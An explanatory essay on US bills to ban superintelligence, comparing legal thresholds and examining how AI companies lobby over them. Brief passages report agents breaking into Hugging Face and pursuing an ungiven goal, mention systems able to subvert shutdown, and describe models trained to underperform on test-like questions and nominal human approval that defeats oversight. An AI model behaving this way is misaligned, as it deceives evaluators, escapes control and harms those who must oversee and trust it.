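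Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither had left committee by the latest reports. The Los Angeles Times considered them unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress, and they will lapse if they have not passed when it ends in early January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, which would give companies another chance to influence the definitions. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, has urged Democrats to put the ban and the pause at the top of their agenda from "day 1".

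### Counting operations

A training-compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is a rough guide to what the model can do. It is useful because a developer can estimate that amount before training starts, and an inspector can check it against records of chips and electricity.

The thresholds in current laws and bills differ in size and, more importantly, in what happens to a developer who crosses them.

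| Law or bill | Threshold | Consequence of crossing it | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk", which brings duties such as testing and reporting incidents | European Commission |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | At least 10²⁵ | Pause, then a charter and approval | The new department's secretary, every year |
| S. 2938 | More than 10²⁶ | Disclosure to the government before deployment | The energy secretary may propose a new definition |

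The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets a developer whose model is above the threshold argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model powerful enough.

S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. MIRI's favourable review, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), explains that developers would have to give information about a covered system to a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying it. Publishing an open-source model would count as deployment, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the minimum fine for violations at $1 million a day. The bill would not itself ban anything, but within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, and the options for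 study include nationalisation, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket.

A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover many more firms outside the frontier labs than a threshold of 10²⁶. The big models of early 2025 had already reached 10²⁵, and Aguirre's proposed cap is a hundred times higher than that. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach 10²⁵. If renting the chip costs $2 an hour, the run would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Reaching 10²⁶ would cost about $140 million.

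It also covers firms that have done little training themselves. The coding company's fine-tuning takes little computing, but the underlying model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so the company would have to stop fine-tuning during the pause. A competitor that used the same model with only written instructions could probably carry on. The coding company would have good reason to ask for an exemption for small adaptations, and the imaging company would have a commercial reason to oppose it if coding firms were about to move into medicine.

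Developers can get under a compute threshold by finding more efficient training methods or by training a small model on a larger one's answers. They can also let a modest model work much longer on each question, which uses computing power after training. The assistant company is legal under the 10²⁵ line, although its product covers far more occupations than the coding company's.

The yearly adjustment is meant to deal with such changes, but it would also give firms a reason to lobby every year. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, after three years a developer can match today's 10²⁵-operation model with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations. A secretary who cared only about danger might then lower the threshold. The imaging company could support this without being affected, since its models are far below either number. The assistant company would argue that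 a lower threshold burdens small developers whose products are harmless. Both arguments might be right, and each would also benefit the firm making it.

The definition in S. 2938 is harder to change. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the secretary can only "propose" a new definition by rule, and Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket. A firm would have to persuade many legislators instead of one official. But an outdated threshold might stay in force for years because Congress was busy with other matters.

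### "Match or exceed"

A capability test is closer to what people fear about general AI, because it measures what a system can do rather than what it cost to train. But its effect depends on small details of wording, and the sponsors of the superintelligence ban changed their wording within three weeks.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". It also covered systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their 23 September press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". It did not mention AI that only matches human performance or AI that someone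 could easily modify to reach the threshold.

The invented assistant equals or beats professionals at 70 of its 100 tasks, so it would probably fall under the first definition. It beats them at only 40, fewer than half, so it would be legal under the second. A system that equalled professionals at all 100 tasks but beat them at none would also be legal under the second definition.

The choice between "match or exceed" and "exceed" could also affect real products. Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released its model Astra, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A company that says its model has reached human level would risk a ban under the first wording but not under the second.

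The change may have had nothing to do with lobbying, since "exceed" fits the bill's title better. A narrow-tool firm would still want "match" restored, while a frontier lab would want to keep "exceed".

Either wording leaves open which humans the system is compared with. Say the assistant scores 80 percent on a law exam, while an average adult scores 35, a practising lawyer 78 and the best lawyers 95. The assistant does far better than the average adult and well below the best lawyers. It is hard to tell whether it is better than the practising lawyer, because on a 200-question exam its score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. The examiners would need more than 1,500 questions to reduce that to two points. A rule that prohibits anything "not clearly worse" than a practising lawyer would cover this system, but a rule that prohibits only what is "clearly better" would not.

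A company could evade the test by training its model to do badly on questions that look like a test, or by submitting a weakened version and selling the missing abilities later as add-ons. The earlier phrase about easy modification would have made the second method harder, but it would also have left honest developers unsure what others might do with their products.

Competitors could also argue over the list of precursor abilities. Most language models can deceive someone if a user asks them to write a convincing lie. A coding agent may be able to edit the program that runs it, which an official could call modifying its own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This is a serious concern, but the assistant company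 could cite it to argue that its competitor's coding agent is illegal because customers write machine-learning software with the agent.

A law could ban a product that has a dangerous ability, or only require the company to fix it. On 3 September a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, included systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban. Under the one-page summary, the new agency would instead supervise the removal of that ability. A company's competitors would much prefer the ban, because a company that only had to fix its product might be back in the market within months.

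### Working alone

An autonomy test would limit how long a system can act, or how many steps it can take, without a person's approval. A one-hour limit would make the coding company's overnight agent illegal but would not affect the other two companies. The definition of superintelligence in S. 2938 refers to both long autonomous operation and performance compared with humans.

This test would appeal most to firms whose customers already check everything. The imaging company could promise that a doctor would sign each report, since doctors already do. Doctors might join the campaign because the rule would also protect their jobs. The assistant company might support the rule too, until it wanted to sell its own agent.

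The simplest evasion is to employ someone to click "approve". If one supervisor oversees 40 coding agents and each asks for permission every two minutes, she has to make a decision every three seconds. The company could truthfully say that a person had approved every action, but she could not have understood most of them. Legislators could require meaningful review, but then officials would have to decide what counts as meaningful, and companies would lobby over that.

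A developer could also sell a model that only answers questions and let customers write the short program that feeds its answers back to it so that it keeps working. A law could again cover systems that are easy to modify in this way, but that might include nearly every good general model, including the assistant, which currently waits for each request. The coding company would have an interest in pointing this out.

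### Counting tasks

A limit on breadth would prohibit a system that was competent at too many things. It would suit specialists with their own models, such as the imaging company, because their products are already narrow. It would hurt the assistant company most, even if the assistant were mediocre at everything.

The result for the coding company depends on whether the agency examines the finished product or the underlying model. The company's agent works only on software, but the rented model it runs on can also write poems and explain tax law. The company would therefore press for a rule based on the finished product. The imaging company might prefer a rule based on the model, and could reasonably argue that this is safer because a customer who got around the coding company's restrictions would have a general system.

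If the agency looked only at products, the assistant company could divide its assistant into 40 separate programs, one for each occupation, and each would pass even though they all ran on the same model. If the agency looked only at models, it would prohibit thousands of narrow tools that use a general one. Either way, someone would also have to decide what counts as a single task. Reading X-rays, reading brain scans and measuring tumours could count as three tasks or as parts of one, radiology.

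### What the maker says it is for

The EU AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" uses. It identifies most of these by a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. For instance, a program for ranking job applicants is normally high-risk, while one sold for writing emails usually isn't, even if it could also rank applicants. But anyone who changes the email program's purpose to a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties.

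OpenAI lobbied over where this line should fall. In September 2022 it sent European officials a paper that Billy Perrigo of Time obtained and reported on the following June. In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI also objected to a proposed amendment that would have treated systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if their text or images could pass as human work. It thought the Act's separate rules on labelling AI output were enough.

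Google and Microsoft had similarly argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that choose to apply AI to a high-risk use. This is reasonable, since the developer of a general model can't foresee every use. It would also have moved much of the cost from the labs to the firms that adapt their models, including many narrow-tool firms.

The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave developers of general-purpose AI a shorter list of duties instead of treating their models as inherently high-risk. The final Act added the 10²⁵ presumption. OpenAI got much of what it had asked for on the high-risk category, but its paper may not have been the cause. Two larger companies had lobbied for much the same thing, and legislators may have agreed with the argument on its merits.

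Under a European-style purpose test, the invented imaging company would face strict rules because it sells a medical device, even though it is the furthest from general AI. The invented assistant company would face fewer rules, provided its brochure did not recommend the assistant for diagnosing patients. A ban on systems "intended for general use" would instead be stricter on the assistant company, but that company could avoid it by describing its product as an office tool and changing nothing else. Purpose is the easiest of these tests to evade because it relies on the company's own description of its product.

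### Who would be legal

The table shows how each line would apply to the three companies, assuming the agency tests finished products but counts the computing behind a rented model.

| What the law prohibits | Imaging company | Coding company | Assistant company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ or more training operations | Legal | Illegal | Legal |
| Exceeding professionals at most of the 100 tasks | Legal | Legal | Legal |
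| Matching or exceeding them at most of the 100 | Legal | Legal | Illegal |
| Working for over an hour without approval | Legal | Illegal | Legal |
| Competence at more than 20 of the 100 tasks | Legal | Legal | Illegal |
| Being sold for general use | Legal | Legal | Illegal until it changes its description |

The imaging company's product would be legal under every line, so the company can back whichever line would most hurt the competitor it fears. The assistant company and the coding company would each try to get the other's product banned. The assistant company gains from a line based on compute or autonomy, while the coding company gains from one based on breadth or on matching human performance.

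Raising the compute threshold to 10²⁶, as in S. 2938, would make the coding company legal as well. Aguirre's definition would too, because it counts a system as general AI only if it combines autonomy, generality and capability. The imaging model is only capable, the coding agent is capable and autonomous, and the assistant is general and fairly capable, so none of them is general AI. A line that requires all three properties is harder to use against a particular competitor, but it also lets a developer avoid the ban by removing one property on paper, for example by adding the supervisor who approves 1,200 actions an hour.

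### Old models, charters and tests

Even if the line is well drawn, the rules around it can keep competitors out. The superintelligence bill's pause appears to treat released models more leniently than unreleased ones. This is a form of grandfathering, and labs could profit from an exemption for the models they already sell. A lab that expected the pause would hurry to release whatever it had, perhaps before finishing safety tests. It might also claim that a preview for 20 chosen customers counted as a release.

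The ban on modifying covered systems limits this advantage, because an old model would slowly fall behind. But it could also stop a company from fixing a security flaw. Companies would reasonably ask for a maintenance exemption, and if the law defined maintenance too broadly, the owners of old models could keep improving them while new competitors stayed out.

Firms could also prolong the pause without mentioning safety. The pause would end only when the department was fully staffed and had written its rules, and Congress would have to pay for the staff. A company whose products were below the threshold could lobby for a small budget, perhaps by arguing that this would save taxpayers money, and the department might never fill all its positions.

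After the pause, developers of advanced systems would need charters and approvals, and getting them would cost money even if the government charged no fees. If approval for one version cost $4 million, a company with annual revenue of $2 billion would spend 0.2 percent of it, while one with $20 million would spend 20 percent. With four new versions a year, the smaller company would spend 80 percent of its revenue on approvals. Salop and Scheffman described this cost advantage, which would protect large labs from small ones at least as much as it would protect tool firms from labs.

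A company that could influence the tests might not need to change the law. The hypothetical assistant beats professionals at 40 of the 100 tasks. If the agency replaced 20 tasks that the assistant does badly with 20 that it does well, the assistant would beat professionals at 60 and become illegal without having changed. An imaging company with good contacts at the agency could suggest the new tasks and truthfully say that they are common in modern offices.

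Under the bill, an advisory board of AI experts would give the department independent advice. Their independence may be hard to ensure because many AI experts have worked for AI companies, own shares in them or hope to work for them.

### Some lines bend less than others

A supporter of the ban could reply that every enforceable law needs a line, and that some company will benefit wherever it falls. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is not aimed at people with fast cars, even though driving at 49 is hardly safer than driving at 51. Without a legal line, each company would draw its own. In a September press release, Sanders's office pointed out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all said they would stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and claimed that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. Casar called limits based on a company's own risk tolerance "not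 how this works in any other industry".

This reply is right that a line's usefulness to some firm is no reason to reject it, but some lines are still better than others. A number fixed in a statute is hard for lobbyists to reinterpret, but engineers can design systems that stay under it. A description such as "exceeds human performance across most domains" is harder to engineer around, but it gives officials more to interpret and lobbyists more chance to influence them. Compute is therefore probably the hardest of the five for lobbyists to reinterpret, and intended purpose the easiest. Autonomy could come fairly close to compute if the law counted actions from a system's records, though the records would not show whether the supervisor had paid attention.

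The EU combines the two approaches by using compute to decide which models to examine more closely. A developer who crosses the threshold by accident can then explain why its model is harmless, so a mistake in the threshold does much less damage than it would if crossing it made the model illegal. But the examination again relies on judgement, and a company with good lawyers will be better at explaining itself than a start-up.

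It also matters how closely the line follows the danger. The colour rules for margarine had nothing to do with whether it was safe to eat. Training compute is a better basis, since models trained with much more of it have usually been more capable, but the connection is loose and weakens as methods improve. If researchers showed that an old threshold no longer tracked capability, a tool firm that still defended it would be in much the same position as the dairies that defended the colour rules.

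## What have AI companies lobbied for so far?

Until 2026, AI companies mostly lobbied for weaker rules or for none. That year OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for binding safety rules on the most advanced models, and critics accused them of trying to form a cartel. Neither company asked for a ban on general AI, and no company that makes narrow AI tools is publicly known to have done so, although some of these toolmakers would probably have the most lasting interest in keeping a ban.

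### What experts saw in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on 17 interviews about American AI policy that Kevin Wei and three colleagues held in January and February 2024. They spoke to two people who had worked for Congress, five researchers, and staff from ten think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups, four of them European. They contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews were anonymous, which probably made people franker but also makes their examples harder to check.

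Wei and his colleagues asked interviewees what regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it. They then showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came first. It included arguing that regulation would help China win an AI race and publishing voluntary safety policies that officials might later use as a template for the law. Advocacy came second. Industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023.

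The weak rules that interviewees feared included ones that move duties from the developers of general models to the firms that use them, as OpenAI's lobbying over the EU AI Act would have done. Only three interviewees mentioned the use of AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One thought developers were not yet seeking protection because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run could cost a billion dollars, presumably because the cost already kept newcomers out.

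Interviewees suggested several reasons why some companies did ask for regulation. Some might sincerely care about public safety. Others might want to embarrass a competitor that was behaving unpopularly. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that it pays nothing extra and its competitors have to catch up.

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also warn that their sample was not random and that they looked only for harmful influence. The counts show which methods the experts noticed, not which ones changed a law, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. One reason for doubting that companies wanted protection no longer holds, because the labs now have large businesses to protect. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year by August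 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

### OpenAI changes its position

On 9 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the United States needed "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". He wanted Congress to adopt testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and compulsory reports of serious incidents before it adjourned in December (The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). OpenAI also asked for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", or checks a model must go through before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

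OpenAI endorsed four California bills on the same day: two on audits and outside evaluation of AI systems, one on biological threats and one on chatbots used by children. OpenAI said it "did not endorse" some of them earlier, but NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had lobbied against some of them.

OpenAI's stated reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. But in July, agents that OpenAI was testing had also broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and legislators were already talking about new rules. A company that expects regulation anyway has a reason to help write it, whether or not the company is worried about safety.

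According to NDTV, OpenAI wanted the rules to cover only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, and did not want them used to restrict open models. If Congress followed this advice, a start-up that makes contract-checking software would pay nothing to comply, nor would most developers of open models. The rules would cost OpenAI money and could delay its next release. The proposal is therefore a poor way to keep small firms out, though it could still slow down a company that was about to build a similarly powerful model.

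OpenAI may also have wanted a federal law to give it relief from state laws. It had long preferred one national law to a different law in every state. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that, in a framework published that June, OpenAI had worked out pre-emption, under which federal law overrides state law, far more fully than the tests, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. This could be because OpenAI mainly wanted relief from state laws, or because it had left the hard technical details for later. The September endorsements count somewhat against the first explanation, because OpenAI promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acted.

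### "Pacing does not mean halting"

Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons. AI was improving much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

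He proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly as much access as employees. Anthropic committed to this and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

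Amodei was explicit that this was not a ban, writing that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and evaluators to confirm that they had. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk also responded favourably. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, was critical. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post in which he told OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead and slow down by themselves. He accused them of pretending to need a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He argued that they had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission.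 He added that they had a selfish reason to be careful, since they could be liable for enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

### Why a slowdown looks like a cartel

Labs would want to slow down together. Suppose two labs each make a profit of $10 billion a year. Slowing down saves a lab $2 billion in training costs, but if only one slows, it loses customers worth $3 billion in profit to the other.

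| | Lab A's profit | Lab B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Only A slows | $9 billion | $13 billion |
| Both slow | $12 billion | $12 billion |

Neither lab wants to slow down alone, but both gain if they slow down together. Each could then make another $1 billion by secretly speeding up again, so they need both an agreement and a way to check on each other. Companies that fix prices need both too. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and he wrote that a coordinated strategy would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

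Two labs that cared only about preventing a disaster would need the same arrangement, because each would fear that the other was racing ahead. We can therefore infer little about Amodei's motive from the form of his proposal. He could not simply agree a delay with his competitors, because an agreement between rivals to delay better products may break American antitrust law, and courts have been unsympathetic to safety as an excuse. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. A writer in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the labs, but is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

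In the passages his critics quote, Amodei asked for less than a suspension of antitrust law. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him as wanting the government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as saying that regulating every American frontier company would work best, since it would bind those that refused to cooperate. If Congress set the limit, the labs would not be fixing it among themselves. Each could still make the extra $2 billion in the example, so a legal slowdown can be as profitable as an illegal one.

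The accusation came from several political directions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), in the liberal Washington Monthly, calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, treats the evaluators as a textbook case of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks governments to put it on everyone else. That makes Anthropic both the preacher and the bootlegger in Yandle's theory. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and objects to letting the industry police itself.

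Most of these are opinion pieces that infer a motive from who would benefit, which falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The complaint about the evaluators' independence is more specific. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator. The American Conservative reports that METR gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Congress could address this concern by having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators.

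Sacks's claim that the frontier was a duopoly was less well supported. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last ranked first on an index of coding ability, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even in a duopoly, the lab that slowed down first would lose customers to the other. Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily would work only if the labs accepted that loss, or if customers valued reliability as much as he thought.

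### What Anthropic said in reply

Sacks had made an earlier version of the charge, accusing Amodei of using fear to get rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. His evidence, Kahn reports, was that many of the laws Anthropic favoured exempted companies with low revenue or low training costs, or covered only the most advanced models.

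Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and slower frontier development overall. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would apply only to frontier companies. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

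Amodei also answered Sacks on liability. Critics had suspected that the labs would offer to accept regulation in return for protection from lawsuits. He wrote that regulation "should not weaken" existing liability and that obeying the new law should not shield a company from lawsuits. He wanted a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and strongly agrees with both points. But he thinks the labs have given evaluators less access than they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

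The speed limit is the best test of the staffer's suspicion that Anthropic only wanted the law to require what it was already doing. Anthropic had barred any new model that advanced the frontier from helping with research on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei asked Congress to require 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long, which does not fit that suspicion.

The rule could even help Anthropic's competitors. Suppose a 75-day waiting period delays the leading lab's next model by 75 days. If the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, a competitor 90 days behind can keep working normally and cut the gap to 15 days. If it applies to every frontier lab's new models, everyone is slower and the gap stays at 90 days. The leader would much prefer the second version, so the choice of which models the wait covers would be better evidence of its motives than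 the length of the wait.

### Testing, pacing and prohibition

Both labs have supported government power to stop a dangerous model, which is easy to confuse with support for a ban.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests, outside assessment and incident reports | Supports | Supports |
| Power to stop a particular model | Supports checks before release | Supports blocks on training, internal use or release |
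| A slower pace at the frontier | Altman agrees with the idea | Supports, with a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| A halt to AI development | No known support | Opposes |
| A permanent ban on superintelligence | No known support | No known support |

Anthropic has fairly consistently favored regulating AI over stopping its development. In June 2026 Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* alongside a proposal for government testing modeled on aircraft safety. The only outright prohibition mentioned in Axios' coverage, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), is on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, though the headline could be read as a call to ban general AI. In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. He added that Anthropic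 would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

OpenAI came closest to supporting a prohibition when it said of AI that improves itself without human involvement, "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". This conditional promise covers only one way of building AI and would leave OpenAI free to develop general AI by other methods.

Under a testing law, a company can usually sell its model unless an official objects, whereas a ban keeps the model off the market until legislators act. Tool firms would therefore gain much less from a testing law than from a ban. In the earlier example, the tool industry earns an extra $400 million a year while general AI is illegal. The ban was worth $1,333 million to it, but a single delay of 75 days would be worth only about $82 million.

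But Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the waiting period. If the agency extended it repeatedly, the delay would start to work like a ban, and tool firms could lobby for each extension without publicly supporting one. Nobody has reported a tool firm doing this, and the waiting period is still only a proposal.

### Money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mainly through two networks of super PACs. These are funds that may spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they do not give the money to a candidate. NDTV Profit compared the two networks after the vote.

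| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman, Ron Conway | Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

Andreessen and Conway are venture capitalists, and Brockman is OpenAI's president. Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

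Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost in June, but the fight also hurt Leading the Future, because OpenAI's employees objected and Brockman backed out of a second planned donation of $25 million. Conway distanced himself from the group in October.

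Leading the Future's 41 winners are weak evidence that it was far more successful than Public First, because it spread its money widely and backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) shows the same problem with the win total of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

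Public First took more risks. The winning candidates it backed included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a major state law on AI. No one can say how much its money helped, because voters were already worried about AI. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

Neither network campaigned for a ban on general AI. People who profit from AI funded both sides of the argument about regulation. Positions also differed within OpenAI, whose president gave $25 million to a group that wanted light rules. A few months later, the company asked Congress for strict ones.

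The elections also affect how hard a ban would be to repeal. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. In 2026 that requirement helped companies that wanted no new rules. If Congress ever passed a ban, the same requirement would help the firms that wanted to keep it, because they would need only 41 senators to block repeal.

### Do technology firms look for moats?

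Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, has argued that technology firms have rarely sought rules that protect incumbents from competitors. If he is right, the butter and taxi industries may be a poor guide to how AI companies will lobby.

Up to 2024, AI companies mostly lobbied for weaker rules, not for rules that would hold back competitors. Experts in an interview study worried far more about weak rules than about rules that shield companies from competition. One of them said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. The French lab Mistral lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act through its co-founder Cédric O, a former government official, and did not ask for rules to hold back others. Leading the Future continued this pattern in 2026 with at least $54 million.

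Il Foglio argues the opposite, that companies usually want rules that suit them. It notes that reported spending on federal lobbying in the United States reached $5.3 billion in 2025, and reasons that companies would not pay so much to get fewer rules. This does not follow, because companies also lobby for contracts, subsidies and lower taxes, and stopping a single costly bill can be worth a great deal of money.

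The labs' 2026 proposals are better evidence against Ball, since Anthropic and OpenAI did ask for new rules that would bind their competitors. Whether these rules amount to a moat depends on which competitors they bind. Townhall argues that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb easily and a start-up cannot. That would be a good objection if the rules applied to everyone, but both labs say they want to cover only the frontier. An exempt start-up would not have to pay for audits until it grew large enough to lose its exemption, while a company like Meta or xAI would have to pay immediately.

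Open-weight models are the hardest case. Townhall estimates that they trail the best closed models by about four months, which makes them a serious threat to the labs' prices. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of wanting to restrict them, and compares this to drug companies designing the approval process for generics. Amodei has said he favours rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks, and OpenAI said safety rules should not restrict open models at all. If either lab later backed a test that even a harmless open model could not pass, the case that it was lobbying to block competition would be much stronger.

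Accusations of capture can also serve a commercial purpose. Wei and his colleagues question whether some of these accusations are sincere, particularly those made by companies, and Andreessen's firm is one of their examples. Investors in companies that want to catch up with the labs gain if the public sees every safety rule as a trick.

For now, Ball's claim holds better for the industry as a whole than for Anthropic and OpenAI, its two leading safety advocates. The regulation they have asked for could protect them from some rivals, but it would most clearly affect their own products. We can't infer much from this about how narrow-tool firms would lobby, because a ban on general AI would protect them by restricting other companies' products.

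### Where are the narrow-tool firms?

No narrow-tool firm is publicly known to have lobbied for a ban on general AI, or to have supported the superintelligence bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September. The little that is known about such firms suggests they would oppose such measures.

Perplexity sells a fairly specialised product, an AI search engine, and was reportedly an early backer of Leading the Future, which favours lighter rules. The gift isn't direct evidence of Perplexity's position on a ban, because the group formed in August 2025, more than a year before the bill. It is also unsurprising, since Perplexity offers its customers models from several frontier labs and benefits when those models improve.

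After Amodei's second essay, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that rules for frontier labs would let the incumbents write the law and "close the club", Freedom Bunker reports. He also worried about the officials who would have the power to switch AI off. He was criticizing Amodei's plan, not a ban, but someone who distrusts that much government power over AI is unlikely to want more of it. His post is one founder's opinion, and there is no sign that Argil has lobbied on the question.

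This silence is some evidence against the prediction that tool firms would defend a ban. Dairy farmers and broadcasters asked for new restrictions once a rival began to take their customers. Legal publishers and software companies had reason to fear the same in February 2026, when their shares fell after Anthropic released its office tools. If seeking protection from general AI were an obvious commercial strategy, one of them might have tried it by now.

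This is weak evidence of how tool firms would act under a ban. Few people expected the bill to pass, so tool firms had little reason to spend money campaigning for it. Many of them also rent their models from the labs and may not want to anger a supplier. And it is easier to defend profits a firm already earns than to campaign for profits it might never earn. The prediction concerns firms that have earned money under a ban for years, and no such firm exists yet.

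Trade associations could speak for firms that prefer to stay quiet. But two of the European experts told Wei and his colleagues that larger companies tend to have more control over an association's decisions, so an association that included both OpenAI and a maker of contract-checking software would be unlikely to call for a ban. Tool firms would need their own association. US antitrust law would let them campaign together against general AI even if their only aim was to suppress a competitor. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, when it ruled against truckers who had sued a group of railways over a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking.

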